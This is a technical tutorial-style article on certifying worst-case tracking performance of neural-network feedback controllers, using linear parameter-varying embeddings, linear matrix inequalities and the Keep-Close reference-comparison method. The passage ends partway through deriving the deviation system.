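# Certifying the worst-case performance of neural-network controllers with linear parameter-varying models and linear matrix inequalities

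## What a worst-case performance certificate states, and the tools it uses

A feedback controller, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, repeatedly measures a physical system and corrects it. Engineers have traditionally written the correction rule as a formula, often a linear one, and proved properties of it before using it on hardware. Some designs now train a neural network to supply the rule, but the network's nonlinear functions make the classical proofs hard to apply. This is a problem in fields like aerospace, where engineers want a proof before anything flies.

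A worst-case performance certificate is a proof of an upper bound on how badly the controlled system can perform, valid for every input and every modelling error in a set that the analyst fixes in advance. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) certifies closeness by bounding how far the output of a network-controlled system can stray from the output of a trusted loop with a conventional controller. An earlier version of the method appeared in a preprint, *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (2022). The method leaves the trained network unchanged and is used to decide whether to trust it.

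### The loop

Engineers call the thing to be steered the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers that fixes what it will do next, such as the angle and angular velocity of a robot arm. The controller π, here the trained network, receives a command d (where the arm should go) together with the state, and returns the control input u (a motor torque). The output y collects whatever the user cares about. Zenati and Aouf write the loop as

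dx/dt = Ax + Bu + B̃δ,  y = Cx + Du + D̃δ,  u = π(d, x),  δ = Δ(y).

The matrices A, B, C and D describe the nominal plant, which is the plant as modelled. The signal δ carries the effects of what the model gets wrong, such as a time delay, unmodelled dynamics or a nonlinearity in a joint. The analyst knows only that the operator Δ belongs to a given set. Rieber (2007), in *Control of Uncertain Systems with ℓ1 and Quadratic Performance Objectives*, points out that some mismatch between model and reality, called uncertainty, always remains, and that engineers often deliberately accept more of it to keep their design models simple.

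Most textbook loops also have a disturbance w, an outside influence such as a gust of wind. In the loop above, the command is the only signal from outside, and δ is a response to y. A gust that blows independently of the plant would need its own input. Adding one is routine, but the bound would then have to include that input.

### Simulation bounds the worst case from below

Suppose an engineer wants to know the largest possible ratio of error size to input size. She simulates ten thousand runs with random commands and random modelling errors, and the largest ratio she sees is 0.31. This shows only that the true worst case is at least 0.31, and more runs may raise that lower bound. The worst case is a supremum over all admissible trajectories, and each simulation covers only one. Because commands are functions of time, they form an infinite-dimensional set, and even ten million samples would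 leave almost all of it untested.

A certificate gives an upper bound on the same quantity. If a proof gives 0.40, the true worst case lies between 0.31 and 0.40, so the certified figure is at most 29 per cent too high. The gap between a certified bound and the true worst case is called conservatism. Simulation is useful even to someone who has a proof, because without a lower bound they cannot tell whether 0.40 is tight or ten times too large.

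The certified figure is guaranteed only under the proof's assumptions. If the proof allows for delays of up to 20 milliseconds and the real delay is 50, the 0.40 figure may not hold for the real plant.

### Norm, gain, and a proof in one line

The L2 norm measures the size of a signal over all time as a single number, ‖w‖₂ = (∫ |w(t)|² dt)^½. The L2 gain of a system is the largest ratio ‖z‖₂ / ‖w‖₂ of output norm to input norm. *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* (Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 1994) defines this as the supremum over all nonzero trajectories that start from x(0) = 0, so that no initially stored energy contributes to the output.

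Consider the smallest interesting example, dx/dt = −2x + w, with x itself as the output. Left alone, x decays to zero; w pushes it away. Let V = 2x². Differentiating along the motion gives

dV/dt = 4x(−2x + w) = w² − 4x² − (w − 2x)².

The last square is never negative, so dV/dt ≤ w² − 4x². Integrate from 0 to any time T, starting at x(0) = 0:

2x(T)² ≤ ∫ w² dt − 4 ∫ x² dt.

The left side is also nonnegative, so ∫ x² dt ≤ ¼ ∫ w² dt, and the L2 gain is at most 1/2. This bound holds for every input w of finite norm, including inputs that simulations would be unlikely to test.

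Simulating the same system gives lower bounds on the worst-case ratio of norms. If w is held at 1 for one second and then set to zero, the ratio is 0.377. Pulses of ten and one hundred seconds give 0.487 and 0.499. The ratios approach 1/2 but do not reach it, because equality would require w = 2x at every moment, and a system that starts at rest under that rule stays at rest.

The function V is a storage function, a non-negative function of the state that represents stored energy. *Dissipative Systems Theory* (van der Schaft, 2017) gives the general definition, in which a system is dissipative if the energy stored at a later time never exceeds the energy stored earlier plus the energy that came in from outside in between. This is the dissipation inequality, and the rate at which energy comes in, w² − 4x² in the example, is the supply rate. The supply rate determines what the inequality proves.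 With a supply rate of γ²|w|² − |z|², or any positive multiple of it, the inequality proves that the gain is at most γ.

If the system in the example does not start at rest, its initial store is added to the bound, which becomes ∫ x² dt ≤ ¼ ∫ w² dt + ½ x(0)². A command to hold a robot arm at 30 degrees forever has an infinite L2 norm, so a bound on total norms gives no useful limit on the response. The inequality up to time T still holds, because the proof does not require T to be infinite, but its right-hand side grows for as long as the command lasts.

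### Letting a computer find the storage function

V = 2x² may look like a lucky guess. To find it systematically, write V = px² with p unknown and demand dV/dt + x² − γ²w² ≤ 0 for all x and w. Substituting the dynamics turns the demand into

(1 − 4p)x² + 2pxw − γ²w² ≤ 0,

which holds for all x and w exactly when the symmetric matrix with rows (1 − 4p, p) and (p, −γ²) is negative semidefinite. That amounts to p > 1/4 and γ² ≥ p²/(4p − 1). Choosing p = 1 proves a gain of at most 0.577, which is true but loose. The best choice is p = 1/2, which gives γ = 1/2 and is the earlier V divided by four.

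A condition of this type is called a linear matrix inequality, or LMI. It requires a symmetric matrix to be positive or negative definite, and the unknowns (here p and γ²) enter that matrix affinely, so no unknown multiplies another. With more states, p becomes a matrix P, V becomes xᵀPx, and a computer solves the inequality. The solutions of an LMI form a convex set, so a solver cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not global. Boyd and colleagues trace the idea to about 1890, when Lyapunov showed that dx/dt = Ax is stable if and only if some positive definite P makes AᵀP + PA negative definite. Efficient algorithms for general LMIs came only in 1988, from Nesterov and Nemirovskii.

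For a fixed linear system, the smallest γ that the LMI yields is the exact L2 gain, under the mild condition that the model has no redundant states. If the system can vary, this γ may be larger than the true gain. Failure to find a P for a given γ then shows only that no storage function of the form xᵀPx proves that bound, and the system may still satisfy it.

### From one system to a family

A linear parameter-varying (LPV) system is a linear system whose matrices depend on a parameter that changes in time within a known set. A standard case is an aircraft whose response depends on airspeed. The earlier example becomes LPV if the constant 2 is replaced by a coefficient a(t) that may vary arbitrarily fast between 2 and 3, giving dx/dt = −a(t)x + w. The storage function V = 2x² still works. Its derivative is −4a(t)x² + 4xw, which is at most −8x² + 4xw because a(t) ≥ 2, and the rest of the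 proof is unchanged. The same V therefore covers every system with a(t) in this range. In larger problems, the analyst often describes the set of matrices by its corners and solves one LMI per corner with a common P. By convexity, the same P then works for every matrix in the set.

LPV systems matter here because a nonlinear system can be rewritten as one, a step called embedding. For example, in the system dx/dt = −2x − tanh(x) + w, the ratio tanh(x)/x always lies between 0 and 1, so the system behaves like dx/dt = −a(t)x + w with a(t) between 2 and 3, and its gain is at most 1/2. Every trajectory of the nonlinear system is also a trajectory of the LPV system, so whatever holds for all the LPV system's trajectories holds for the nonlinear system. Boyd and colleagues warn that embedding can be very conservative, because the LPV system usually has many trajectories that the original system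 could never follow, and the proof has to cover those too.

### Stable, bounded in gain, or close to a reference

Papers on neural-network controllers prove several different things with very similar-looking matrix inequalities, and it is easy to read one for another.

Stability means that the state returns to rest when the loop's inputs are switched off. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) certifies this property by setting the controller's constant offsets to zero and deriving conditions under which the state decays exponentially from any starting point. Such a certificate does not bound the error when inputs act on the loop. For example, the system dx/dt = −0.01x + w is stable, but its L2 gain from w to x is 100.

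A gain bound applies when external inputs act on the closed loop. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) certifies a bound on the gain from disturbance to output, using the supply rate for gain given above. A small gain is desirable for rejecting disturbances but can be the wrong goal for following commands, because a controller that did not respond to its command would have zero gain from command to output.

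Showing that a loop stays close to a reference requires comparing the two loops. Let the real loop be dx/dt = −2x + d and the reference be dx̂/dt = −2x̂ + 2d, where d is the command and both start at rest. Both loops are stable and have modest gains. When the command is held at 1, the reference settles at 1 but the real loop settles at 1/2. Neither a stability proof nor a gain bound for the real loop would reveal this difference. It appears in the deviation z = x − x̂, which obeys dz/dt = −2z − d and has a gain of 1/2 from the command.

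Zenati and Aouf measure the deviation z = y − ŷ against the command and the reference state together. Their certified number γ satisfies

‖y − ŷ‖₂ < γ (‖d‖₂² + ‖x̂‖₂²)^½.

The worst ratio depends on the choice of denominator. In the example just given, the same two loops with the same miss have a worst ratio of 0.5 relative to the command alone and about 0.354 with their denominator. Reading γ = 0.354 as "within 35 per cent of the command" would therefore be too optimistic.

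An L2 bound also doesn't determine the shape of the deviation. A deviation of 0.05 that lasts 100 seconds has the same norm, 0.5, as a deviation of 5 that lasts a hundredth of a second, but the two are very different for a lander close to the ground. Rieber notes that quadratic criteria generally limit peak errors only indirectly. Keep-Close has a second number, σ, for the peak.

An intermediate notion compares a loop with itself. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses one LMI to show that any two trajectories of the loop converge to each other when the external input is zero, and to certify an upper bound on the incremental gain (the difference between two outputs relative to the difference between two inputs). A loop can meet both conditions and still behave very differently from what its designer intended, because neither condition compares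 it with a reference model.

### The chain of steps

A certificate of closeness combines these tools in a fixed order. The analyst first replaces the network with a matrix gain that varies within known limits, which makes the loop an LPV system. The analyst then subtracts the reference loop, which leaves a system whose state is the deviation ζ = x − x̂. This deviation starts at zero if both loops start from the same known state. Next, the analyst uses quadratic inequalities integrated over time to bound the two remaining terms, the plant uncertainty and the training error (the difference between the network and the conventional controller at the same reference state and command). A solver then looks for a storage function that satisfies the LMI for every admissible value of the gain, and returns γ. Finally, the analyst must check that the trajectory stays in the region where the limits on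 the gain and the training error hold, because the solver's result does not cover trajectories that leave it.

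## Replacing the neural network by a gain that varies within limits

The certificate begins by removing the network's nonlinear functions from the problem, and a plant with one state is enough to show how. Take dx/dt = x + u. This plant is unstable: without control, any nonzero x doubles about every 0.7 time units. Let the trained network be a single neuron plus a linear path for the command, which is r in this example:

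u = −4 tanh(x) + 3r.

tanh rises from −1 to 1, with a slope of 1 at zero that shrinks on either side. Near zero, the network therefore acts like a proportional controller with gain −4, which is more than enough to stabilise the plant. Far from zero, tanh saturates, so the stabilising part of u never exceeds 4 in magnitude, and x diverges once it is large enough.

Three embeddings of the tanh term are common. They differ in which signal the varying gain multiplies, and that choice determines what the analyst can prove.

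### The secant form

Let φ be the activation, the fixed nonlinear function inside a neuron (here tanh), and let v be the weighted sum that enters it. A straight line from the origin to the point (v, φ(v)) on the graph has slope θ(v) = φ(v)/v, so

φ(v) = θ(v) v

with no approximation. For tanh the slope tends to 1 as v goes to zero and falls towards 0 as |v| grows. On |v| ≤ R it lies between tanh(R)/R and 1, and this interval becomes the range of the varying parameter.

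With r = 0 the example becomes dx/dt = (1 − 4θ)x, so |x| shrinks whenever θ > 1/4. This condition holds for |x| below 3.997, the value at which tanh(x) = x/4. The secant form gives the exact limit here, because the loop has equilibria at x = ±3.997 and any trajectory that starts farther from zero grows without bound.

Kazuo Tanaka applied this approach to neural control in 1996. He modeled loops containing neural networks as linear differential inclusions, which are equivalent to LPV systems for this kind of analysis, and looked for a common storage function.

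Engineers use the same technique on nonlinear plants. *Nonlinear parameter-varying embeddings for nonlinear state estimation* (2026) rewrites the equations of a two-link robot arm with factors such as sin(q)/q, where q is a joint angle. This factor extends continuously to 1 at q = 0. The arm has four states, and the rewritten equations use ten varying parameters.

With several variables, the factorisation is no longer unique. The product x₁x₂ can be treated as a gain x₂ acting on x₁ or as a gain x₁ acting on x₂, and the two choices give LPV systems that differ in conservatism. Some earlier automatic methods searched through all such choices, but Olucha, Koelewijn and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Linear Parameter-Varying Modeling of Nonlinear Systems* that the number of choices grows very rapidly.

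The secant form describes one signal, measured from a rest point at zero. It is a poor tool for comparing two moving trajectories. Write θ for the slope at x and θ̂ for the slope at x̂. Then

tanh(x) − tanh(x̂) = θ(x − x̂) + (θ − θ̂)x̂.

The last term does not contain the deviation x − x̂. Both slopes lie between 0.76 and 1 on |x| ≤ 1. If the analysis keeps only that interval, it must allow for a last term as large as 0.24|x̂| even when x = x̂, so the proof would have to hold even if this term drove two identical trajectories apart.

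### The Jacobian form

Keep-Close is about the difference between two loops, so it applies the gain to that difference:

π(d, x) − π(d, x̂) = Λ(x − x̂).

Both terms contain the same command d, so in the example the two copies of 3r cancel, leaving Λ = −4(tanh(x) − tanh(x̂))/(x − x̂). By the single-variable mean value theorem, Λ equals −4 sech²(c) for some c between x̂ and x, where sech² is the slope of tanh. Limits on the slope over a region therefore also limit Λ for every pair of states in that region.

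| Region | Secant gain, −4θ | Jacobian gain, Λ |
|---|---|---|
| \|x\| ≤ 0.5 | −4 to −3.70 | −4 to −3.15 |
| \|x\| ≤ 1 | −4 to −3.05 | −4 to −1.68 |
| \|x\| ≤ 2 | −4 to −1.93 | −4 to −0.28 |

(A proof needs limits rounded outward. The exact upper limit of Λ on |x| ≤ 0.5 is −3.1458, so the interval should end at −3.14.)

The plant needs a gain below −1. The secant gain meets this requirement up to x = 3.997, but the Jacobian gain only up to x = 1.317, where 4 sech²(x) = 1. The Jacobian limit is lower because the Jacobian form is used to prove a stronger claim, that any two trajectories under the same command approach one another. This claim is false beyond 1.317. For example, with r = 0, trajectories starting at 1.4 and 1.5 both fall towards zero, but the upper one falls more slowly (at 2.121 per unit time, against 2.141), so the gap between them at first widens. A method that proves convergence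 of all pairs therefore cannot cover this region, whatever the storage function.

### One intermediate point is not enough

For a network with a single output, the mean value theorem guarantees a point c on the segment from x̂ to x at which the derivative of π gives the exact Λ. With two or more outputs, there may be no such point. For example, the function (cos t, sin t) returns to its starting value as t goes from 0 to 2π, so its total change is zero. But its derivative (−sin t, cos t) has length 1 at every t, so no value of the derivative, multiplied by 2π, equals that change.

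There are two correct versions. In the row-wise version each output gets its own intermediate point. For the circle, t = π makes the derivative of the cosine vanish and t = π/2 does the same for the sine. The other version averages the Jacobian along the segment. Let g(λ) = π(d, x̂ + λ(x − x̂)), which runs from the reference value to the real one as λ goes from 0 to 1. The chain rule gives the derivative of g, and integrating it gives

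π(d, x) − π(d, x̂) = [ ∫₀¹ (∂π/∂x)(d, x̂ + λ(x − x̂)) dλ ] (x − x̂).

The bracket is Λ, and the identity is exact for any number of outputs.

Olucha and colleagues, following a 2023 thesis by Koelewijn, use this integral to convert nonlinear plants into LPV form automatically. The integral fixes the factorisation, so nobody has to decide how to split a product. Their software offers symbolic integration, which is exact but can fail on complicated expressions, and numerical integration as a fallback. For y = tanh(x), with zero as the second point, the average slope is tanh(x)/x, so the secant form is the special case in which one of the two trajectories stays at rest. Olucha and colleagues use "global embedding" only for a model that reproduces the nonlinear equations exactly at every state and input in the region. A common alternative is to interpolate between linear models fitted at selected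 operating points, but this only approximates the plant, so a proof about the approximation does not carry over to the plant itself.

The two correct versions give sets of different sizes. In the circle example, the Jacobians form the unit circle, their averages fill the disc inside it, and choosing each row separately gives the square around it. The true Λ is the zero vector, which lies in the disc and the square but not on the circle, so an analyst who checks only the Jacobians that occur at individual points will miss it.

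In the journal version, Zenati and Aouf state the single-point form for vector-valued functions and build Λ on it. The earlier preprint, *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, has the row-wise form, so the error arose after the preprint. Of the two case studies on which Zenati and Aouf try the method, it affects the planetary lander, whose network has three outputs, but not the robot arm, whose network has one.

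How serious this problem is depends on the storage function. If P is constant and the control input does not feed directly into the measured output, as in the lander, a matrix inequality that holds for every Jacobian in the region also holds for their averages, by convexity, so the conclusion still holds. But the Keep-Close theorem also permits a P that changes with the intermediate point c. With several outputs there is no such c, and even with one output the mean value theorem does not guarantee that c moves smoothly in time, as the Keep-Close theorem requires.

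Keep-Close takes the idea of turning a difference into a gain from the design of observers, which are algorithms that estimate a plant's state from its measurements. Zemouche, Boutayeb and Bara used the mean value theorem for this purpose in 2005. In their problem, x̂ is an estimate of the state. The estimation error corresponds to the deviation from the reference in Keep-Close, and the algebra is the same.

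### Neuron by neuron

The remaining embedding opens the network up. It leaves all the weights exact and replaces each activation by its own varying gain. Shah and Cortés (2025), in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, use a convenient way to write this, in which the outputs of all hidden neurons go into one long vector s. The whole network then becomes

s = φ(Fs + Gx + b),  u = Hs + b₀,

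where F holds the weights between hidden layers, G the weights from the input and H the weights to the output. Although s appears on both sides, the equation has exactly one solution, because each layer depends only on the layers before it. Now compare two inputs x and x̂. The change in each neuron's output is some factor θᵢ times the change in its input, and θᵢ lies between the smallest and largest slope of the activation (0 and 1 for tanh). With all the θᵢ on the diagonal of a matrix Θ,

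Λ = H(I − ΘF)⁻¹ΘG.

For a single hidden layer, F is zero and this reduces to Λ = HΘG. The running example has only one neuron, so its neuron-by-neuron form and its Jacobian form are the same.

Shah and Cortés apply the technique to networks that model the plant, and use those networks to design a controller. Earlier, in the 1990s, Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor developed *NLq theory*, which represents neural control loops as alternating layers of linear maps and bounded nonlinearities, and derived matrix inequalities for the stability of these loops.

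Letting each neuron's slope vary independently ignores the fact that the neurons share an input. For the two-neuron network u = tanh(x) − ½ tanh(2x) on |x| ≤ 1, the true slope, sech²(x) − sech²(2x), stays between 0 and 0.42. This slope is θ₁ − θ₂, where θ₁ = sech²(x) lies between 0.42 and 1 and θ₂ = sech²(2x) lies between 0.07 and 1. If θ₁ and θ₂ may vary independently, their difference can be anything from −0.58 to 0.93. That interval is more than three times as wide as the true one and includes negative slopes and slopes above 0.42, which the network never has on this range.

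On the other hand, the form keeps relations between the entries of Λ that separate limits would lose. Suppose one hidden neuron connects six inputs to three outputs. All 18 entries of Λ are then multiples of the same θ, so the possible matrices form a line segment. Separate limits on the 18 entries would allow every matrix in an 18-dimensional box around that segment.

### Biases and kinks

Real networks add a constant, called a bias, to the input of each neuron, and the secant form then fails. For example, the neuron tanh(x + 1) has output 0.76 at x = 0, so the ratio of its output to x is unbounded near zero. The usual remedy is to measure all signals relative to their values at an equilibrium. With the equilibrium at x = 0, the ratio becomes (tanh(x + 1) − tanh(1))/x, which lies between 0 and 1. Shah and Cortés do this for every neuron at once by subtracting the values that the internal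 signals take at the desired equilibrium. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* uses zero offsets, so the problem does not arise there.

In the Jacobian form, the biases cancel from the difference but still shift the point at which the activation's slope is evaluated. If the example's network were −4 tanh(x + 1) + 3r, the argument of tanh would run from 0 to 2 on |x| ≤ 1, and the upper limit of Λ would be −0.28 instead of −1.68. A command inside the activation also shifts this point, so the limits on Λ must hold for every admissible command as well as every state.

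Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, v) and has a kink at zero. Zenati and Aouf exclude it because their argument requires a differentiable network, and they suggest switched-system methods as future work. The one-variable mean value theorem fails for ReLU. For example, if u = −4 max(0, x), going from x̂ = −1 to x = 3 changes u by −12 over a distance of 4, a ratio of −3, but the slope is −4 for x > 0 and 0 for x < 0.

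The gain replacement still works, however, because −3 lies between the two slopes. The generalised Jacobian makes this argument general. At a kink, it is the smallest convex set containing all the limits of ordinary Jacobians at nearby smooth points, so for a single ReLU at zero it is the whole interval from 0 to 1. *Stability-certified reinforcement learning* (Jin and Lavaei, 2018), which certifies stability from limits on each entry of a controller's gradient, cites Rademacher's theorem, by which a locally Lipschitz function (one whose output changes at most in proportion to the change in its input near each point) is differentiable at almost every point. ReLU networks are locally Lipschitz, so there are always smooth points nearby from which to take the limits. The neuron-by-neuron form needs even less theory, because the ratio for each ReLU lies between 0 and 1 whether or not a segment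 crosses a kink. Λ would therefore cause little trouble in a ReLU version of Keep-Close, but the training error would need a new treatment because Zenati and Aouf differentiate it at the origin.

### Finding limits that hold everywhere

The analysis so far assumes known limits on Λ. For a layered network, the chain rule gives the Jacobian as a product of weight matrices and diagonal matrices of activation slopes, and the simplest way to bound it is interval arithmetic. This method starts from an interval for each state and command, computes the interval that each neuron's input can reach, finds the range of slopes on that interval, and multiplies the ranges through the product. It gives the exact limits for the running example, but for tanh(x) − ½ tanh(2x) it gives −0.58 to 0.93, the same loose range as before and for the same reason. Dividing the region into pieces tightens the range. By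 symmetry, only x from 0 to 1 needs to be considered, and treating the two halves of that interval separately gives −0.21 to 0.72. More pieces tighten the range further, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Bound propagation refines interval arithmetic by passing linear functions of the input through the layers instead of plain numbers, which preserves some of the dependence between neurons. Semidefinite programs, which are optimisation problems with LMI constraints, usually bound the size of Λ as a whole. For the running example such a bound would be 4, which allows any gain from −4 to 4, including gains that destabilise the plant. Bounding the distance from a central value avoids this problem, since Λ stays within 1.16 of −2.84 on |x| ≤ 1. Mixed-integer programs use a binary variable for the on or off state of each ReLU and can find the exact extremes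 of an entry, but in the worst case the computation required doubles with every neuron. For tanh they first need piecewise-linear bounds on the activation.

The published robot-arm study shows why the limits deserve care. Zenati and Aouf give the gain from the arm's angle to the motor torque as

2.16 s / (1 − 0.90 s),

where s is the slope of tanh in the hidden layer. (The denominator arises because this network also receives its own output.) As s runs from 0 to 1, the gain runs from 0 to 21.6. For any constant gain above 10 the equations for the arm's deviation are unstable, and no storage function can prove a bound over a range that includes such a value.

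They also give 10.21 as the derivative of the training error with respect to the angle at the origin. Adding the reference controller's gain of 1 gives a network gain of 11.21 there, so either a printed number is wrong or the deviation equations are unstable at the origin. The formula is also too simple because it uses a single s for the slopes of all 13 hidden neurons, which is correct only if those slopes are equal. For the lander, Zenati and Aouf print no numerical limits on Λ.

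Limits taken from Jacobians at sampled points can only err by being too narrow, which is unsafe, just as simulation can only underestimate the worst case. Suppose training leaves a small extra term 0.01 tanh(1000(x − 0.505)) in the network. This term changes the output by at most 0.02 as x varies, but its slope reaches 10 at x = 0.505. On a grid with spacing 0.01, the nearest samples are at 0.50 and 0.51, where the slope is below 0.002.

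Samples can support a proof if the analyst also has a bound on how fast the Jacobian changes. In the running example, the slope of Λ never exceeds 3.08, so with a grid spacing of 0.01, any value between samples is within 0.016 of the value at the nearest sample. Widening the sampled range by 0.016 at each end gives limits that hold everywhere. But with six inputs, a grid of 100 points per axis has a trillion points. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses maxima over evaluated samples as some of the bounds in its stability certificate, which proves those bounds only if a separate argument covers the points between samples.

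### The number of corners

Once each entry of Λ has a lower and an upper limit, the possible matrices fill a box, and the analyst can test the matrix inequality at its corners. A box in k dimensions has 2ᵏ corners, so the running example, with one parameter, has two, and the two-link arm, with ten, has 1,024. The lander's network has six inputs and three outputs, so its gain matrix has 18 entries. If they all vary independently, the box has 2¹⁸ = 262,144 corners. The same P must satisfy the inequality at every corner, so the solver has to handle all 262,144 matrix constraints in a single problem.

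Counting neurons instead of entries is hopeless for this network, which has three hidden layers of 40 neurons and hence 2¹²⁰ corners, more than 10³⁶. Methods that work neuron by neuron therefore avoid corners altogether. If Δv is the change in a tanh neuron's input and Δφ the change in its output, then

Δφ (Δv − Δφ) ≥ 0,

because the ratio of the two lies between 0 and 1. The analyst multiplies each neuron's inequality by a non-negative weight, adds them up, and lets the solver choose the weights along with P. The lander's network would need 120 weights. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* uses one weight per activation in this way, and for a fixed controller and decay rate its stability condition is an LMI. Shah and Cortés acknowledge that the quadratic inequalities add some conservatism of their own.

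Another option is to use fewer parameters. When the matrices must depend affinely on the parameters, the automatic conversion by Olucha and colleagues assigns one parameter to each nonlinear entry, and they recommend reducing the number afterwards. Sadeghzadeh and Tóth (2020), in *Linear Parameter-Varying Embedding of Nonlinear Models with Reduced Conservativeness*, approximate the nonlinear functions by polynomials. They then analyse the approximation error with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which data vary most. Sadeghzadeh, Sharif and Tóth (2020), in *Affine Linear Parameter-Varying Embedding of Nonlinear Models*, let the user choose between a complete embedding and a simpler, approximate one.

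Going from 18 parameters to 4 would cut the number of corners from 262,144 to 16. For a certificate, however, the smaller model must still contain every matrix that the network can produce, or the analyst must bound what it leaves out and include that remainder in the proof as an extra uncertainty. Models learned from data raise a similar issue. *Learning Surrogate LPV State-Space Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Olucha, Das and Tóth, 2026) estimates an LPV model from measured inputs and outputs and attaches confidence bounds to its predictions. These bounds hold with a stated probability under the assumed statistical model, whereas a worst-case certificate needs limits that no admissible trajectory can violate.

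## Subtracting a reference model to obtain the tracking error

The Jacobian gain Λ acts on the difference between two states, so using it requires a second trajectory, which Keep-Close takes from the reference model. The simpler approach of embedding the real loop as an LPV system and certifying its gain in the usual way, with x = 0 as the rest point, can miss an important failure in a controller that has to follow commands, even if the certificate is correct.

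### A loop certified at zero can oscillate at another set point

A set point is a constant value at which the controller should hold the output. Koelewijn, Sales Mazzoccante and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Guaranteeing Asymptotic Stability in LPV Control of Nonlinear Systems*, built a small loop that passes the standard LPV test and then fails to hold one. Their plant is dx/dt = −x − x³ + u. With their controller, the loop becomes

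dx/dt = −(2 + ρ)x + (5 + 2ρ)q + r + w,  dq/dt = r − x,  ρ = x²,

where r is the command, w a disturbance and q the controller's running total of past errors. Since q keeps changing until x equals r, engineers expect a controller of this type to remove any steady error.

The LPV analysis lets ρ vary freely between 0 and 9, which covers |x| ≤ 3. Koelewijn and colleagues scaled the inputs for commands of about 1.5 and disturbances of about 8, and computed an L2 gain of 0.98, which meets their specification of at most 1. They then simulated the loop with r = 0.5 and constant disturbances between 0 and −8. For disturbances near zero, x settled at 0.5. At −7 and −8, x oscillated around the set point indefinitely, although |x| stayed below 3.

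The set point x = 0.5 becomes unstable when w falls below −6.94. To hold x there, q must equal (0.625 − w)/5.5. Near that point, the slope of dx/dt with respect to x is −2.75 + 2q, which turns positive once w is below this threshold. In the LPV model, the corresponding value is −(2 + ρ) = −2.25, whatever the disturbance. The two differ because ρ changes with x, and this change multiplies the values of x and q at the set point. At the origin both values are zero, so a test there cannot detect the effect. The same leftover term made the secant form a poor tool for comparing two trajectories.

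Koelewijn and colleagues give the general version. If V measures the squared distance to a set point, its derivative contains a term that the matrix inequality guarantees is negative, plus a term that vanishes only when ρ has settled at its set-point value. In standard LPV analysis, ρ is an external signal, so one can assume that it settles. In the nonlinear loop, however, ρ is x², so it settles only if x does, which is what has to be proved.

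The gain bound of 0.98 is still valid. Under a constant disturbance, the error it allows keeps growing with time, so a permanent oscillation can satisfy it. According to *Nonlinear Tracking and Rejection using Linear Parameter-Varying Control* (2021), engineers mistook such bounds for guarantees of convergence partly because LPV controllers worked well in so many applications.

### Comparing any two trajectories, or one trajectory with a reference

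One remedy is to demand a guarantee for every pair of trajectories. The incremental L2 gain is the smallest γ for which

‖z₁ − z₂‖ ≤ γ ‖w₁ − w₂‖

holds for any two inputs w₁ and w₂ and their outputs z₁ and z₂, when both trajectories start from the same state and both norms run up to the same time T. If staying at rest is one of the trajectories, choosing it as the second recovers the ordinary gain, so the incremental gain is never smaller. For linear systems the two are equal.

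In the running example, dx/dt = x − 4 tanh(x) + 3r, commands of at most 0.68 in magnitude keep |x| below 1 if the loop starts at rest. On that range the ordinary gain from r to x is about 1.47, but the incremental gain is about 4.4 because tanh is flatter near x = 1. For example, raising a held command from 0.67 to 0.68 moves the settled state from 0.951 to 0.991, about four times the change in the command.

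*Virtual control contraction metrics* (Wang, Tóth and colleagues, 2024) ranks the possible guarantees by strength. Stability at one set point does not imply stability at all set points, which does not imply that all trajectories converge to one another. The paper also notes that, for smooth systems, an incremental gain bound is equivalent to the same bound on the system's linearisations along all its trajectories. This is why limits on a Jacobian can prove statements about trajectories that are far apart. *Linear Parameter-Varying Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2019) took first steps towards designing LPV controllers for incremental stability, and *Equilibrium-Independent Control of Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems via the LPV Framework* (2023) pursues the intermediate goal, a guarantee that does not depend on the set point.

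Wang and colleagues' own method lets the user choose a set of reference trajectories and guarantees convergence only to those. Each must be a trajectory that the undisturbed plant can follow, so a loop that starts on the reference stays there until a disturbance acts on it. Keep-Close also compares the real loop with a chosen reference, but its reference loop has a different controller and no plant uncertainty. The two loops therefore drift apart even if they start together and receive the same command. Keep-Close's bound neither implies nor follows from an incremental bound, which compares one system's responses to two inputs.

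In principle, a fixed reference also makes the task easier. Suppose that in the running example the reference stays within 0.5 of zero while the real state may reach 2. Every Λ between such a pair is below −1.33, which is enough to stabilise the plant. Bounds on the network's slope over the whole range |x| ≤ 2 would allow Λ as high as −0.28, which is not enough. Zenati and Aouf describe Λ through the Jacobian at intermediate points. If an analyst then bounds the Jacobian over the whole region, the analysis again requires all pairs of trajectories to converge and loses this advantage.

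### The deviation system

The derivation needs only subtraction and one added term. The state equations of the real and reference loops are

dx/dt = Ax + Bπ(d, x) + B̃δ,

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bπ*(d, x̂).

Both contain the same A and B, and both loops receive the same command d. With ζ = x − x̂, subtracting the second line from the first gives

dζ/dt = Aζ + B[π(d, x) − π*(d, x̂)] + B̃δ.

The bracket compares two controllers at two different states. To separate these effects, Zenati and Aouf add and subtract π(d, x̂), the output that the network would give at the reference state:

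π(d, x) − π*(d, x̂) = [π(d, x) − π(d, x̂)] + [π(d, x̂) − π*(d, x̂)] = Λζ + α.

The first bracket is one network at two states, so the Jacobian form applies to it. The second is two controllers at one state, which is the training error α. Substituting, and treating the output equations in the same way, gives the deviation system:

dζ/dt = (A + BΛ)ζ + Bα + B̃δ,

z = (C + DΛ)ζ + Dα + D̃δ.

The network now acts as a feedback gain on the error. In the matrix A + BΛ, Λ takes the place of a linear controller's gain, and if its limits are good enough, it pulls the real state back towards the reference. The other two terms, α and δ, push the states apart. α depends only on d and x̂, which the analyst knows in advance. δ depends on the real output y, and none of it cancels because the reference loop has no matching term. Even a perfectly trained network would therefore leave a deviation at most of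 the nonzero set points where the plant model is wrong.

The bracket can also be split the other way, by adding and subtracting π*(d, x). If the conventional controller is linear with a constant gain K*, this gives

dζ/dt = (A + BK*)ζ + Bα(d, x) + B̃δ.

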